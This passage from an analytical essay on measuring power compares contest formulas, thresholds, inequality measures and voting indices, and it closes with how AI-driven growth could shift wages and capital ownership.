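first side's chance = C₁ / (s + C₁ + C₂)

The constant s works like the effort of a third contestant that never changes, and when that contestant wins, neither of the others does. Suppose two laboratories are looking for a cure that both may fail to find, with s = 100. With 60 and 40 units of effort, their chances of success are 30% and 20%, and the chance that neither succeeds is 50%. With 600 and 400 units, their chances rise to 55% and 36%. Each laboratory is nearly twice as likely to find the cure, although the stronger one still makes 60% of the discoveries. Power in this contest is variable-sum because both laboratories gain when the chance that neither succeeds falls, here to 9%.

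In a research contest, a firm's share of the experiments can determine its chance of winning, while the total number of experiments affects how good the winning invention is. Jia and colleagues discuss a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which each firm pays for a number of experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. A firm that runs 6 of 10 experiments has a 60% chance of winning, and so does one that runs 60 of 100. But if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best idea is worth 0.91 on average with 10 experiments and 0.99 with 100.

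### Which form fits real contests

For war, there is one fairly direct test. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted both forms to the numbers of soldiers on each side in 315 seventeenth-century European battles. The ratio form fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −188.2 against −200.8 (higher is better). He also built a more general formula with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. He estimated it at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with the ratio form and far from the difference form.

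Despite these numbers, the difference form predicted results almost as well as the ratio form, getting 65.4% right compared with 67.6%. Hwang calls his conclusion tentative, and he could not repeat the test on his 188 observations from the Second World War because those data record only the ratio of the two sides' strength.

Hwang's estimates of m show that the same advantage can count for very different amounts. The estimate is 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for the Second World War. All else equal, a lead of 60 to 40 would give a 57% chance of winning in the earlier battles and an 80% chance in the later ones. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the earlier figures count soldiers and the later ones estimate combat power. Hwang also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that the way modern armies use their forces can make superior numbers almost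 irrelevant.

Kang's *Lobbying for Power* estimates how spending by American interest groups affected energy policies. On average, all the lobbying together changed the probability that a policy would pass by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because rival groups cancelled each other out. Yet the major energy firms earned an average return of over 130% on what they spent, presumably because the policies were worth so much to them that even a tiny change in probability was a large gain. Rivals can cancel each other out whether shares or levels decide outcomes, so these results don't show which does.

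Work on litigation consists mainly of models. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), success depends on the true degree of fault and on each side's effort. Jia and colleagues describe another model, in which a judge weighs both sides' evidence. If spending makes a side's evidence stronger, each side's chance of winning takes a form like the ratio form. If spending only makes a side more likely to find a piece of evidence of fixed strength, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities of finding such evidence.

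That last version behaves differently from the logistic curve when resources grow, because no probability can exceed one. A rich litigant might have a 60% chance of finding its evidence and a poor one 40%. If both become much richer, their chances might rise to 95% and 90%, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 5. So when outcomes depend on the gap, equal growth favours the stronger side only as long as more resources keep widening the gap.

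Better data may not resolve all this, because researchers rarely observe effort itself and, as Jia and colleagues note, contestants adjust their effort as they see how the contest is going. Choosing between the ratio and difference forms also partly means choosing the scale on which to measure effort, since the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms of the resources. Ana and Ben's shares likewise depended on whether one counted their capacities in states or bits. For battles between armies of known size, the seventeenth-century evidence favours the ratio form. Elsewhere, hardly anyone has tested the assumption that a constant share means a constant chance of winning.

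### Thresholds

Many abilities don't depend on beating anyone. A family that grows enough grain will eat, however much its neighbours have. A worker who has saved enough to move to another town can leave a bad employer. In such cases a party needs to reach some level, and what matters is how its level compares with the requirement:

margin = level / threshold

A party with a margin of one or more can carry out the action in question. Levels are the right measure if the threshold stays fixed while the economy grows. If the threshold grows in proportion to the total, as a majority in an assembly does, the outcome depends on the party's share.

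Most thresholds lie somewhere in between. Suppose the group whose holding rose from 50 units to 100 needed 40 units at the start to be able to leave. If the requirement later rises to 60, leaving has become easier. If it rises to 120, the group can no longer leave, even though its holding has doubled.

Adam Smith gave a well-known example of a rising threshold. He wrote that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The economist Amartya Sen used the example to argue that poverty is absolute in what people are able to do and relative in the goods they need to do it. Appearing in public without shame is the same ability in every century, but it requires more expensive goods in a richer society.

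When people have to buy their food, even the income they need to survive can rise as other people's incomes grow. In Sen's account of the Bengal famine of 1943, wartime spending raised incomes in and around Calcutta and drove up the price of rice, while rural labourers' wages lagged behind. He argued that the supply of rice had not fallen by nearly enough to explain the deaths, though other scholars think the shortage was worse than he believed. His mechanism doesn't depend on that dispute. If a labourer's wage rises from 10 rupees to 15 while the price of a sack of rice rises from 5 rupees to 10, he can buy one and a half sacks instead of two, so his income has fallen in rice although it has risen in rupees. Growth in other people's incomes can starve people who live on wages in this way, but not people who have enough grain stored.

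Self-defence can work like a threshold too. A state that could still destroy several enemy cities after being attacked may deter an enemy with many times as many warheads. Britain has only about 2% of the world's nuclear warheads, but a much larger share would probably add little to its safety. But the number of missiles a state needs depends on the enemy's defences. If five must get through, the state needs five when the enemy can shoot down none and 25 when the enemy can shoot down four in five. A state that doubled its arsenal from ten to twenty while the enemy built those defences would no longer have enough.

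When more people cross a threshold for doing harm, everyone may be worse off. Suppose it takes 100 units of power to poison a city's water, and each of the city's 1,000 adults has 50, so nobody can do it alone. After everyone's holdings double, all 1,000 can. Everyone's share is unchanged, inequality is still zero, and every level has risen. Power hasn't become more concentrated either, since more people can now decide whether the city has safe water. But each adult now depends on the restraint of 999 others.

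A small share can also be enough to block a decision. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any of them alone. A member with 14% could not, although its share would be only a few points smaller. Members can also change the required majority. In the 1970s, when the American share was slipping towards 20%, they raised the majority for such decisions from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto. Tracking only the American share would have shown a steady loss of influence over these decisions, even though the United States could still block them.

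Other vetoes don't depend on shares of anything. A farmer with a thousandth of a district's land can stop a railway if that land includes the only pass the railway can use. The veto lasts until somebody digs a tunnel or the state acquires the power to force a sale. Growth makes both more likely because it makes tunnels affordable and gives others more to gain from getting past the farmer.

### Influence as standing

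Some goods are worth less to their holders when other people have more of them. In a 2006 article, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good *positional* if its absolute value to its holders depends on their place in the distribution. A school-leaving certificate is worth less in the job market once most applicants have a degree, even though the holder knows as much as before.

When people disagree, political influence looks like a clear case of shares deciding outcomes. A minute of television advertising helps a candidate less if the opponent buys ten. John Rawls gave a similar reason for guaranteeing what he called the fair value of the political liberties. He argued that public political debate has limited space, so those with greater means can crowd out the rest.

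Brighouse and Swift conclude that taking a positional good away from those who have most can improve the absolute position of those who have least. Under the ratio form, if the side with 60 units loses 20 and nobody receives them, the chance of the side with 40 rises from 40% to 50%. Philosophers call this levelling down, and the usual objection is that it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. That objection is right about grain, since burning the richest farmer's surplus feeds no one, but wrong about a pure contest, where one side's loss improves the other's chance of winning.

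Influence is positional to the extent that people want different things. Villagers deciding where to dig a well may all want the spot with the most water. If one of them learns to tell from the rocks where water lies, the others are more likely to get the decision they want, even if their share of influence falls. But when the village decides who pays for the well, one villager's gain in influence is likely to be another's loss. Most political questions involve both shared and conflicting aims. The case for treating influence as positional is therefore strong for elections and for dividing a budget, but weaker for decisions that depend mainly on facts.

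The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives another reason to care about relative influence, apart from who gets what. He argues that people object to having less influence than others because it puts them in an inferior position. On this view, a citizen can complain about another's greater say even if every decision turns out well for both. But Kolodny also points out that influence is equal when nobody has any. If a group of seven tosses a coin instead of voting, no member has more say than another or stands above the rest.

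On the Banzhaf measure, the seven voters had equal influence under both unanimity and majority rule, and each had some chance of being decisive. When a coin decides, that chance is zero for everyone. The normalized index is then undefined, because it would have to divide zero by zero. Equal influence therefore rules out the complaint that somebody else has more say, but a person can still complain of having none, and only a higher level of influence would answer that complaint.

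A measure of how equally influence is shared depends on whom it counts. The inhabitants of an occupied country may all have equally little influence over its laws, while the governor whom the occupier sent has more. The inhabitants have most reason to resent this inequality, but an index that covers only them would miss it.

### Power between states

Shares should measure power well in international relations, because states fight wars and the evidence on battles leans towards the ratio form. The Correlates of War project's Composite Index of National Capability puts the United States' share of the world's capabilities at well over a third in 1945 and roughly a seventh by the early 2010s. Much of the 1945 peak came from the ruin of the other great powers. The American economy is many times larger now than in 1945, so the fall in share is a poor guide to what the country can do and a better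 guide to how it would fare against everyone else combined.

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley made a different criticism of the index, arguing that it counts what a state has without subtracting what the state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A large and poor population adds to a country's totals while consuming most of what it produces. The index therefore ranks China as the world's most powerful state from the mid-1990s onward, which Beckley considers implausible for the early part of that period.

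He proposed measuring *net* resources instead. Because few countries have historical accounts of the costs, he used a rough substitute, which is GDP multiplied by GDP per head. Two invented countries show the effect:

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| GDP per head | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| GDP | $1,000 billion | $800 billion |
| GDP × GDP per head, with the large country set at 1 | 1 | 12.8 |

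The large country leads by a quarter in GDP and trails by a factor of almost 13 on Beckley's measure.

Beckley's substitute predicted the winners of past disputes and wars more often than either GDP alone or the capability index did. He also examined long rivalries, including Britain against China in the nineteenth century and Japan against China afterward. China had far more people and, for much of the time, a larger economy, but it repeatedly lost to countries that were richer per head.

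These results are good evidence that gross totals mislead, but weaker evidence for the particular formula. Wealth per head goes along with better technology and administration, which may explain the victories without any need to subtract costs. The formula can also produce odd rankings, such as placing Luxembourg, with an army of around a thousand soldiers, far above Ethiopia. Wealthy states have also lost wars to much poorer ones that cared more about the outcome, as the United States did in Vietnam.

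Beckley objects to what the capability index counts, not to its dividing by a total. If every country's GDP per head doubles, his product of GDP and GDP per head quadruples for all of them, and the small country still leads by a factor of 12.8. But his underlying idea implies that uniform growth can change countries' relative positions. Suppose bare subsistence costs $800 per person, leaving only income above that for other purposes. The large country then has a surplus of $200 billion and the small one $760 billion. If all incomes double and the cost of subsistence stays the same, the surpluses become $1,200 billion and $1,560 billion. The large country's share of the combined surplus rises from 21% to 43%, although its share of GDP is unchanged.

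Equal growth favours the poorer country here because of the threshold, whereas it favoured the stronger army because of the gap. Neither effect would show up in an index that divides GDP by the world total, or in Beckley's substitute.

### Relative gains

The same issue runs through a debate about cooperation between states. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that states often turn down agreements that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. He expressed this with a formula in which a state subtracts something for the gap in gains:

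value of an agreement = own gain − w × (partner's gain − own gain)

The weight w measures how much the state cares about the gap. If a state would gain 5 and its partner 9, the agreement is worth 5 − 4w to the state, so it refuses once w exceeds 1.25. Grieco's example was the 1970s agreements on non-tariff trade barriers, where he thought the European Community had held back when it expected the United States to gain more. That reading is open to doubt, because a government that cares only about its own gain may also reject a lopsided offer in the hope of getting a better one.

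Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains is strongest in a world of two states and fades as the number of states grows. With only two states, it can turn a mutually beneficial deal into something close to a zero-sum conflict. Suppose two states have 10 units each, and a deal brings the first 2 more and the second 3 more. The first state's share falls from 50% to 48%. If there are eight other states of the same size outside the deal, the first state's share rises from 10% to 11.4% and its partner's rises to 12.4%, so both move ahead of the other eight. A state that refused would risk seeing its partner make the deal with one of them instead. Snidal's argument is weaker when two of the ten states are enemies and the rest are too far away to matter, because each enemy then has reason to ignore the outsiders.

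Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, assumed instead that states want only to do well themselves, and asked when a partner's larger gain would still hurt them. He concluded that it would if the partner could use that gain to attack and would benefit from attacking. Where war would do the attacker more harm than good, a state can safely accept the smaller gain. The importance of relative gains then depends on circumstances, which seems right. Belgium today has no military reason to mind if France gains more from a trade deal, but in 1910 it had good reason to watch Germany's growth.

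The contest formulas show that Powell's condition can depend on levels even when shares stay the same. Suppose two states divide a territory worth 100, with the stronger holding 60, and their armies are also in a ratio of 60 to 40. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, and attacking costs the stronger state 20. Now suppose an agreement doubles the territory's value, both armies and the cost of war.

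| | Stronger state's value from peace | Expected value of attacking, ratio form | Expected value of attacking, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 73 − 20 = 53 |
| After everything doubles | 120 | 120 − 40 = 80 | 176 − 40 = 136 |

Attacking is never profitable under the ratio form, but under the difference form it becomes profitable after the agreement. The weaker state would therefore have reason to reject a deal that doubles its wealth and leaves its share unchanged, unless the cost of war rises faster than everything else. At a cost of 80, attacking would bring the stronger state only 96, so the weaker state could sign.

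## Tests that separate a rising tide from concentration

Economists have long had to compare income distributions with different totals, because incomes usually grow while their distribution changes. Their tools for examining shares and levels together also work for power, but one party's gain in power is more likely to leave others worse off. A rival's new regiment makes your army less effective, while a neighbour's raise usually doesn't change what your wages can buy.

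### Splitting a change into growth and share

A level is a share multiplied by a total, so either can change it. The following formula splits any change in level into two parts, with nothing left over:

change in level = (average share × change in total) + (average total × change in share)

Each average is the mean of the values before and after. For the group that went from 50 of 100 units to 100 of 1,000, the growth part is the average share (30%) times the increase in the total (900), or +270 units. The share part is the average total (550) times the change in share (−40 percentage points), or −220 units. The two parts add up to the group's actual gain of 50 units.

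For everyone else, the growth part is +630 and the share part is +220, which add up to their gain of 850. The two growth parts sum to 900, the growth of the total. The two share parts cancel out, and they are all that an index of shares measures.

The formula uses averages because the order of the changes matters. If the total grows first, the group gains 450 while it still has half, then loses 400 when its share drops to 10%. If the share drops first, the group loses 40 and then gains 90. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that order matters whenever factors are multiplied, and recommends averaging over all possible orders. Here, the average gain from growth is 270 and the average loss from the smaller share is 220.

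The economist Anthony Shorrocks developed the method to study inequality and published it in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013). He borrowed it from game theory, where the Shapley–Shubik index averages over the orders in which voters might join a coalition. Audoly and colleagues note that only this method has all four of these properties: the parts add up exactly, their order makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the parts scale and combine in the same way as the outcomes they describe.

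The split is bookkeeping and doesn't show causes. The −220 doesn't mean that others took 220 units from the group, or that the group would have had more if it had kept its share, since the total might then not have grown. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth £1 million and sells most of it to investors, whose money turns it into a company worth £20 million. She now owns 20%, worth £4 million. The growth part of her gain is +£11.4 million and the share part is −£8.4 million, but selling didn't cost her £8.4 million, because the company wouldn't have grown without the sale.

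The result also depends on how often one measures. If the group first fell to 10 units of 100 and the total grew only afterwards, splitting each step separately gives −40 for the change in share and +90 for growth. The net gain is still 50, but comparing only the end points would miss the period in which the group had lost four fifths of its holding.

### Relative and absolute inequality

After a general strike in France in 1968, an agreement raised all wages by 13%, and many of the lowest paid felt cheated. Their share of total wages had not changed, but better-paid workers had received larger raises in francs. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm recalled their reaction in 1976, when he distinguished two ways to measure inequality. *Relative* measures, such as the Gini coefficient, stay the same when every income rises by the same percentage, while *absolute* measures stay the same when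 every income rises by the same amount. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist", and proposed "centrist" measures in between.

The political labels fit only when incomes are growing. When incomes fall, the relative view protects the poor. Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp, in *Global Inequality*, recall the British sailors who opposed a pay cut of one shilling a day in 1931 because it took a larger proportion of their pay than of their officers'.

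The table shows one measure of each kind for two parties. The standard deviation is half the gap between them, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Krtscha measure, which Manfred Krtscha proposed in 1994, is the product of the two.

| Holdings | Coefficient of variation (relative) | Standard deviation (absolute) | Krtscha measure (centrist) |
|---|---|---|---|
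| 60 and 40 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 600 and 400 | 0.20 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 160 and 140 | 0.07 | 10 | 0.7 |

The Krtscha measure stays constant only if half of each extra unit is divided among the parties in proportion to what they already hold and the other half is divided equally. If two parties hold 60 and 40, the first would get 0.55 of the next unit and the second 0.45.

These choices can reverse the conclusions drawn from real data. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimated that the Gini coefficient for income among all the world's people fell from 0.739 to 0.631 between 1975 and 2010. Over the same period, the absolute Gini (the Gini coefficient multiplied by mean income) rose from 3,964 to 6,703, and the Krtscha measure rose by about half. Mean income must therefore have roughly doubled, which outweighed the 15% fall in the Gini. The researchers also calculated that even if every country had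 kept its 2010 income per head but distributed it as evenly as Sweden or Iceland did, absolute inequality would have been well above its 1975 level, because differences between countries had grown so much.

A poor country's income can grow faster than a rich country's for decades while the gap in dollars widens. *Unequal Inequalities Revisited* (Developing Economics, 2017) gives an example in which income per head grows by 5% a year in India and 1.5% in the United States. The dollar gap would widen until India's income reached 30% of the American level, which would take more than three decades. The gap would take almost 70 years to close. Ravallion argues in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate* that opponents in that debate make conflicting factual claims partly because some care about relative inequality and others about absolute inequality.

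For incomes, choosing between a relative and an absolute measure is a value judgment. In experiments by Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell, some participants took the relative view, some the absolute view and some a position in between. When rivals use their holdings as weapons, the choice becomes partly factual, because a relative measure suits contests where the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the rivals' holdings, and an absolute measure suits those where the odds depend on the difference.

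Absolute measures can be awkward because gaps have units. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues point out that switching from dollars to another currency can change which of two distributions counts as more unequal under some measures, including the centrist ones that Kolm proposed. The standard deviation and the Krtscha measure avoid this, but only when the change of unit multiplies every value by the same constant, as a currency conversion does. Their rankings can still change if one counts capacities in bits instead of states.

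Measures of inequality can also miss whether one party holds most of the power. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists the properties that economists usually require of these measures, and one is that inequality shouldn't depend on the size of the population. Holdings of 5 and 10 must therefore count as just as unequal as holdings of 5, 10, 5 and 10, even though one party has a majority only in the first case. The Herfindahl index, which lacks this property, falls from 0.56 to 0.28. It is the better guide here, although it doesn't account for the voting rule either.

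### The generalized Lorenz curve

Measures of inequality leave out whether people have more than before, and averages leave out who has it. Shorrocks found a way to test for both together in 1983. His test starts from the Lorenz curve, which lines people up from poorest to richest and shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive together. Multiplying the curve by mean income gives the *generalized Lorenz curve*. For a group of n people, its height after the k poorest is

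(sum of the k smallest incomes) / n

Shorrocks proved that if one distribution's curve is higher than another's at some points and lower at none, the first distribution will be preferred by everyone who judges a society by adding up a value for each person's income, as long as that value rises with income, but by less and less. These people want everyone to have more, and they care most about those who have least.

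Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, show the advantage of generalized Lorenz curves over ordinary ones with five people who earn 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If only the middle person's income changes, rising to 11, the poorest person's share falls from 6.7% to 6.4% and the ordinary curves cross, so they don't rank the two distributions. The generalized curve doesn't fall anywhere, and it rises from the third person on. If the richest person's income instead drops from 15 to 13, one person has lost and nobody has gained, yet the ordinary curve shows an improvement, while the generalized curve shows a loss.

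If the group's 50 units and a single rival's 50 become 100 and 900, the change passes the test easily:

| | Before: 50 and 50 | After: 100 and 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Height after the poorer party | 50 / 2 = 25 | 100 / 2 = 50 |
| Height after both parties | 100 / 2 = 50 | 1,000 / 2 = 500 |

If the group had ended up with 40 units and the rival with 960, the curve's height after the poorer party would have dropped to 20. The curves would have crossed, and no amount of growth for the rival could have prevented it.

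However, the test compares holdings by rank rather than by person. Suppose Ana has 10 units and Ben 90, and later Ana has 100 and Ben 20. The poorer person's holding has risen from 10 to 20 and the total from 100 to 120, so the change passes, although Ben has lost more than three quarters of what he had. Economists defend this by arguing that it shouldn't matter who holds which position. That is reasonable for judging whether a distribution is fair, but a rising tide requires that no party's level falls, so testing for one means following the same parties over time.

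A deeper objection is that the test assumes a holding is worth the same whatever others hold. That is true of grain but not of soldiers. If the group now has 100 soldiers against 900, its chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 10% under the ratio form with m = 1, and to almost nothing under the difference form with k = 0.05. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) raise a related problem for incomes. Lorenz rankings need not match people's welfare when the income distribution affects prices, as in Sen's account of Bengal.

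One remedy is to apply the test to what the holdings achieve. In the contest under the ratio form, chances of 50% and 50% become 10% and 90%, and the change fails the test because the poorer party's chance has fallen. Chances of winning always sum to one, so the total cannot grow in a pure contest, and the generalized Lorenz curve ranks outcomes the same way as the ordinary one.

The test also works on the unnormalized Banzhaf measure, ψ. The seven voters' switch from unanimity to majority rule passes, because every ψ rises. When one of the three shareholders gains a majority, the change fails, because ψ drops to zero for the other two. But computing ψ requires a known rule for turning holdings into outcomes. Voting bodies have such a rule, but in most of politics people disagree about what it is.

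### Three changes compared

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, hold 40, 30 and 30 units, and any group with more than half the units can decide for all three. At the start, any two parties can decide together, but none can decide alone. The table shows three ways their holdings could change. Party C's results are the same as B's.

| | Even growth | Lopsided growth | Transfer, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
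| Holdings of A, B and C afterwards | 400, 300, 300 | 880, 60, 60 | 60, 20, 20 |
| B's share (30% before) | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| B's level (30 before) | 300 | 60 | 20 |
| B's change in level: growth part, share part | +270, 0 | +162, −132 | 0, −10 |
| Gap between A and B (10 before) | 100 | 820 | 40 |
| Generalized Lorenz curve | Higher throughout | Higher throughout | Lower until the last party, then equal |
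| ψ of A, B and C (1/2 each before) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Party B's share falls much further under lopsided growth than under the transfer, even though lopsided growth doubles B's holding and the transfer cuts it by a third. Someone who looked only at shares would conclude that the growth hurt B more than the transfer did. The absolute gap between the parties is no more reliable, because it is wider after even growth than after the transfer.

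The generalized Lorenz curve groups lopsided growth with even growth, because B and C have more than before in both cases. Decisiveness groups lopsided growth with the transfer, because A can now ignore B and C in both cases. Both measures are therefore needed to tell all three changes apart.

One party can grow faster than the rest without concentrating power. If the holdings had grown to 490, 255 and 255, A's share would have risen from 40% to 49%, but B and C together could still outvote A, and ψ would still be 1/2 for each party. The conclusion also depends on the units carrying votes. If they are only grain, the last row of the table doesn't apply, and uneven growth is a rising tide.

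### A joint test

Economists already combine tests in this way for incomes. Beach (2022), in *Better Off or More Apart?*, provides statistical methods for checking several of them on the same survey data, including the generalized Lorenz curve and a simpler comparison of incomes at each rank. None of these can detect that someone has lost a veto. A joint test for power would have to add questions about what people can do to one another:

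- **Levels:** did every party's level rise?
- **Blocking and removal:** did any party lose the ability to help block a decision or remove whoever makes it?
- **Reversal:** if some party did lose an ability, can it get that ability back without the consent of those who gained?

The question about levels is the easiest to answer, as long as one follows the same parties and measures what their holdings can obtain. For the labourer in Bengal, that means measuring how much rice a day's wages can buy.

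The question about blocking should be whether a party can still make a difference together with others, not whether it has kept a veto. The seven voters who switched from unanimity to majority rule each lost a veto, but all of them became more likely to be decisive in random voting. A test based on vetoes would reject that change. Each of the seven can still make a difference with others, because any four of them can block a proposal. Under lopsided growth, B and C can't block anything even together. This wording would miss smaller losses, such as the fall in each original member's ψ when a group of three grows to seven, so the size of such losses is worth reporting separately.

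The power to remove decision-makers matters because the power to block works only on decisions that come to a vote. Shareholders who can dismiss a manager have some influence over everything the manager does, even matters they never vote on. If they lost that power but kept their vote on the annual accounts, a list of the votes they could still win would change little.

To tell a defeat from a loss of power, we can ask whether the loser could reverse it. A party that loses an election can campaign for the next one, as Read stressed in his account of rule-bound competition. Under lopsided growth, B and C can recover their influence only if A gives up its majority or squanders its holdings. How long recovery would take and how much it would cost also matter, as well as whether it requires the stronger party's consent. When Ana's bridge put the ferry out of business, Ben lost his independent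 way across the river. If the boat is still at the dock, he and his neighbours could have it running again within a week. If the owner has sold it and the crew have moved away, Ana could close the bridge for months before anyone replaced the ferry.

Whether it is good that a change is easy to reverse depends on who can reverse it, and on whether those who lost an ability had it at someone else's expense. Ben's gains from the bridge are easy to reverse too, but Ana is the one who can reverse them. Former slaveholders couldn't undo the abolition of slavery, and nobody would count that against abolition.

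The European Union's 2007 voting rule is a harder case. Every member's ψ rose, so the level of each member's power went up, assuming random voting. Almost every member lost some power to prevent action, but none lost all of it. A member that regrets the change can't easily undo it, because EU treaty changes need every member's agreement, and those that gained most would have little reason to agree. The rule passes the tests for levels and blocking, and the difficulty of reversing it matters mainly to countries like Poland that lost much of their power to block.

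Mann's account of the first states gives a different result. People had been able to refuse a ruler's demands by leaving, but once they depended on irrigated land that they couldn't take with them, they could hardly regain that ability. If his reconstruction is right, this was concentration, even if the society as a whole could do much more.

The test has two weaknesses. It is strict, since almost any large change will reduce somebody's abilities, and failing it doesn't show whether that loss was bad. It also requires someone to decide which parties and decisions to include, so a government could pass by choosing minor decisions on which its opponents still have a say. Weighting decisions by their stakes would make this harder, though people would then disagree about the stakes.

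### One number or several

A single number has the advantage of ranking every change, whereas several measures often disagree and leave the reader to choose. Whoever constructs it must also state how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. *On analyzing the world distribution of income* (Atkinson and Brandolini, 2010) proposes a measure of this kind that covers both poverty and inequality and allows for different views of how much harm inequality does.

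The three changes show what can go wrong when the subject is power. Suppose someone multiplies each party's level by its ψ and adds up the results, which looks like a sensible way to reward both resources and influence:

| | Start | Even growth | Lopsided growth | Transfer, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of level × ψ | 50 | 500 | 880 | 60 |
| Lowest level × ψ of any party | 15 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

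The sum is highest when A takes over, and it rises after the transfer too. Using the lowest value instead avoids this, because A's gains can't offset B's and C's losses. But the lowest value is zero for both lopsided growth and the transfer, although B and C are three times as rich after lopsided growth as after the transfer.

Statisticians looking for alternatives to GDP have had the same argument. *Recommendations of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Report*, by Clerc, Gaini and Blanchet, describes two approaches in the research behind that report, which a commission on economic performance and social progress submitted in 2009. Some researchers build composite indicators, and others build dashboards, which are sets of separate indicators. The chairs of an expert group at the OECD that followed up the commission's work firmly favored a dashboard, arguing that no single metric will ever measure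 the health of a country well.

IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), from an international panel of social scientists, argues that a dashboard and a summary number should always go together, and that the number should determine what goes on the dashboard. Since people disagree about what a good society is, it recommends several summary numbers, each with its own dashboard.

That is good advice where gains in one area can make up for losses in another, as they often can with incomes. It fits power less well, because B can't buy back a lost vote with extra grain if A refuses to sell. Reporting levels, blocking and reversal separately keeps that loss visible. But people may quote whichever result suits them, with A publishing the growth in everyone's holdings and B publishing its share. The definition of a rising tide limits this to some extent. A can truthfully say that B's holdings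 have doubled, but it can't call the change a rising tide while B's vote no longer counts.

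## Growth driven by AI: what rises, what falls and for whom

Workers' share of national income could fall to zero without their total pay falling. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this result from a model of an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, or *compute*, and assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In a response titled *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which allows a rigorous argument about its effects.

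### Why wages need not fall

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. *Supplementary* work, which might include hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. He proves that compute eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may continue to do such work alongside machines, and they may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

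Suppose an economy needs only paperwork and nursing, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. It has 100 workers, each of whom can do one unit of either. A unit of paperwork takes one unit of compute, and a unit of nursing takes four.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
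| 3,600 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

At the start, 50 people do paperwork and 50 do nursing, and together they receive the whole output. The first 100 units of compute take over the paperwork while the workers move into nursing. Further compute makes nursing scarce relative to paperwork, so nurses' pay rises until, at 400 units, it equals the cost of replacing them with compute. After that, compute does some of the nursing and each worker is worth the four units of compute needed to replace her, so total pay stays at 100 however large the economy becomes.

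In his general proof that total pay can't fall, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers producing without AI. They could still make what they made before. If the market paid them less than that, moving them to work without AI would raise the economy's output, and a perfectly competitive economy would already have moved them.

The proof requires compute and skill to be the only scarce inputs. People in an AI-free zone also need land, and AI companies may outbid them for it. Suppose a farmer grows 10 sacks of grain on a rented field and pays 4 in rent. If a data centre offers the landlord the equivalent of 9 sacks, the farmer has to match the offer and keeps one sack instead of six, although the harvest is the same. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to land would still rise combined,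 because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example, the farmer and the landlord still have 10 sacks between them, but the farmer owns no land, so the landlord gains the five sacks the farmer loses.

Total pay can also rise while many workers lose income. Suppose 50 of the 100 workers can only do paperwork and the other 50 can only nurse. Each earned 0.5 before AGI. Once compute does both kinds of work, a nurse earns 1 and a paperwork specialist earns 0.25. Total pay has risen from 50 to 62.5, as the proof requires, but half the workers have lost half their income.

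The speed of such losses depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, each skill's wage moves gradually, and workers have time to leave the tasks that machines are taking over. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, wages can jump. Workers who do the last task that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as someone automates that task.

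The model doesn't predict when labour's share would become small, but estimates cited by Restrepo give some idea. They put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If total computing power tripled every year, it would take 10 to 15 years just to match the brains. The comparison is rough, because machines may need much less computation than a brain does for the same task, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

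### Who owns the machines

Whatever workers don't receive goes to the owners of capital. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revive the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to operate it, so its returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated more of it. Robots that operate without workers would remove this check on concentration, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

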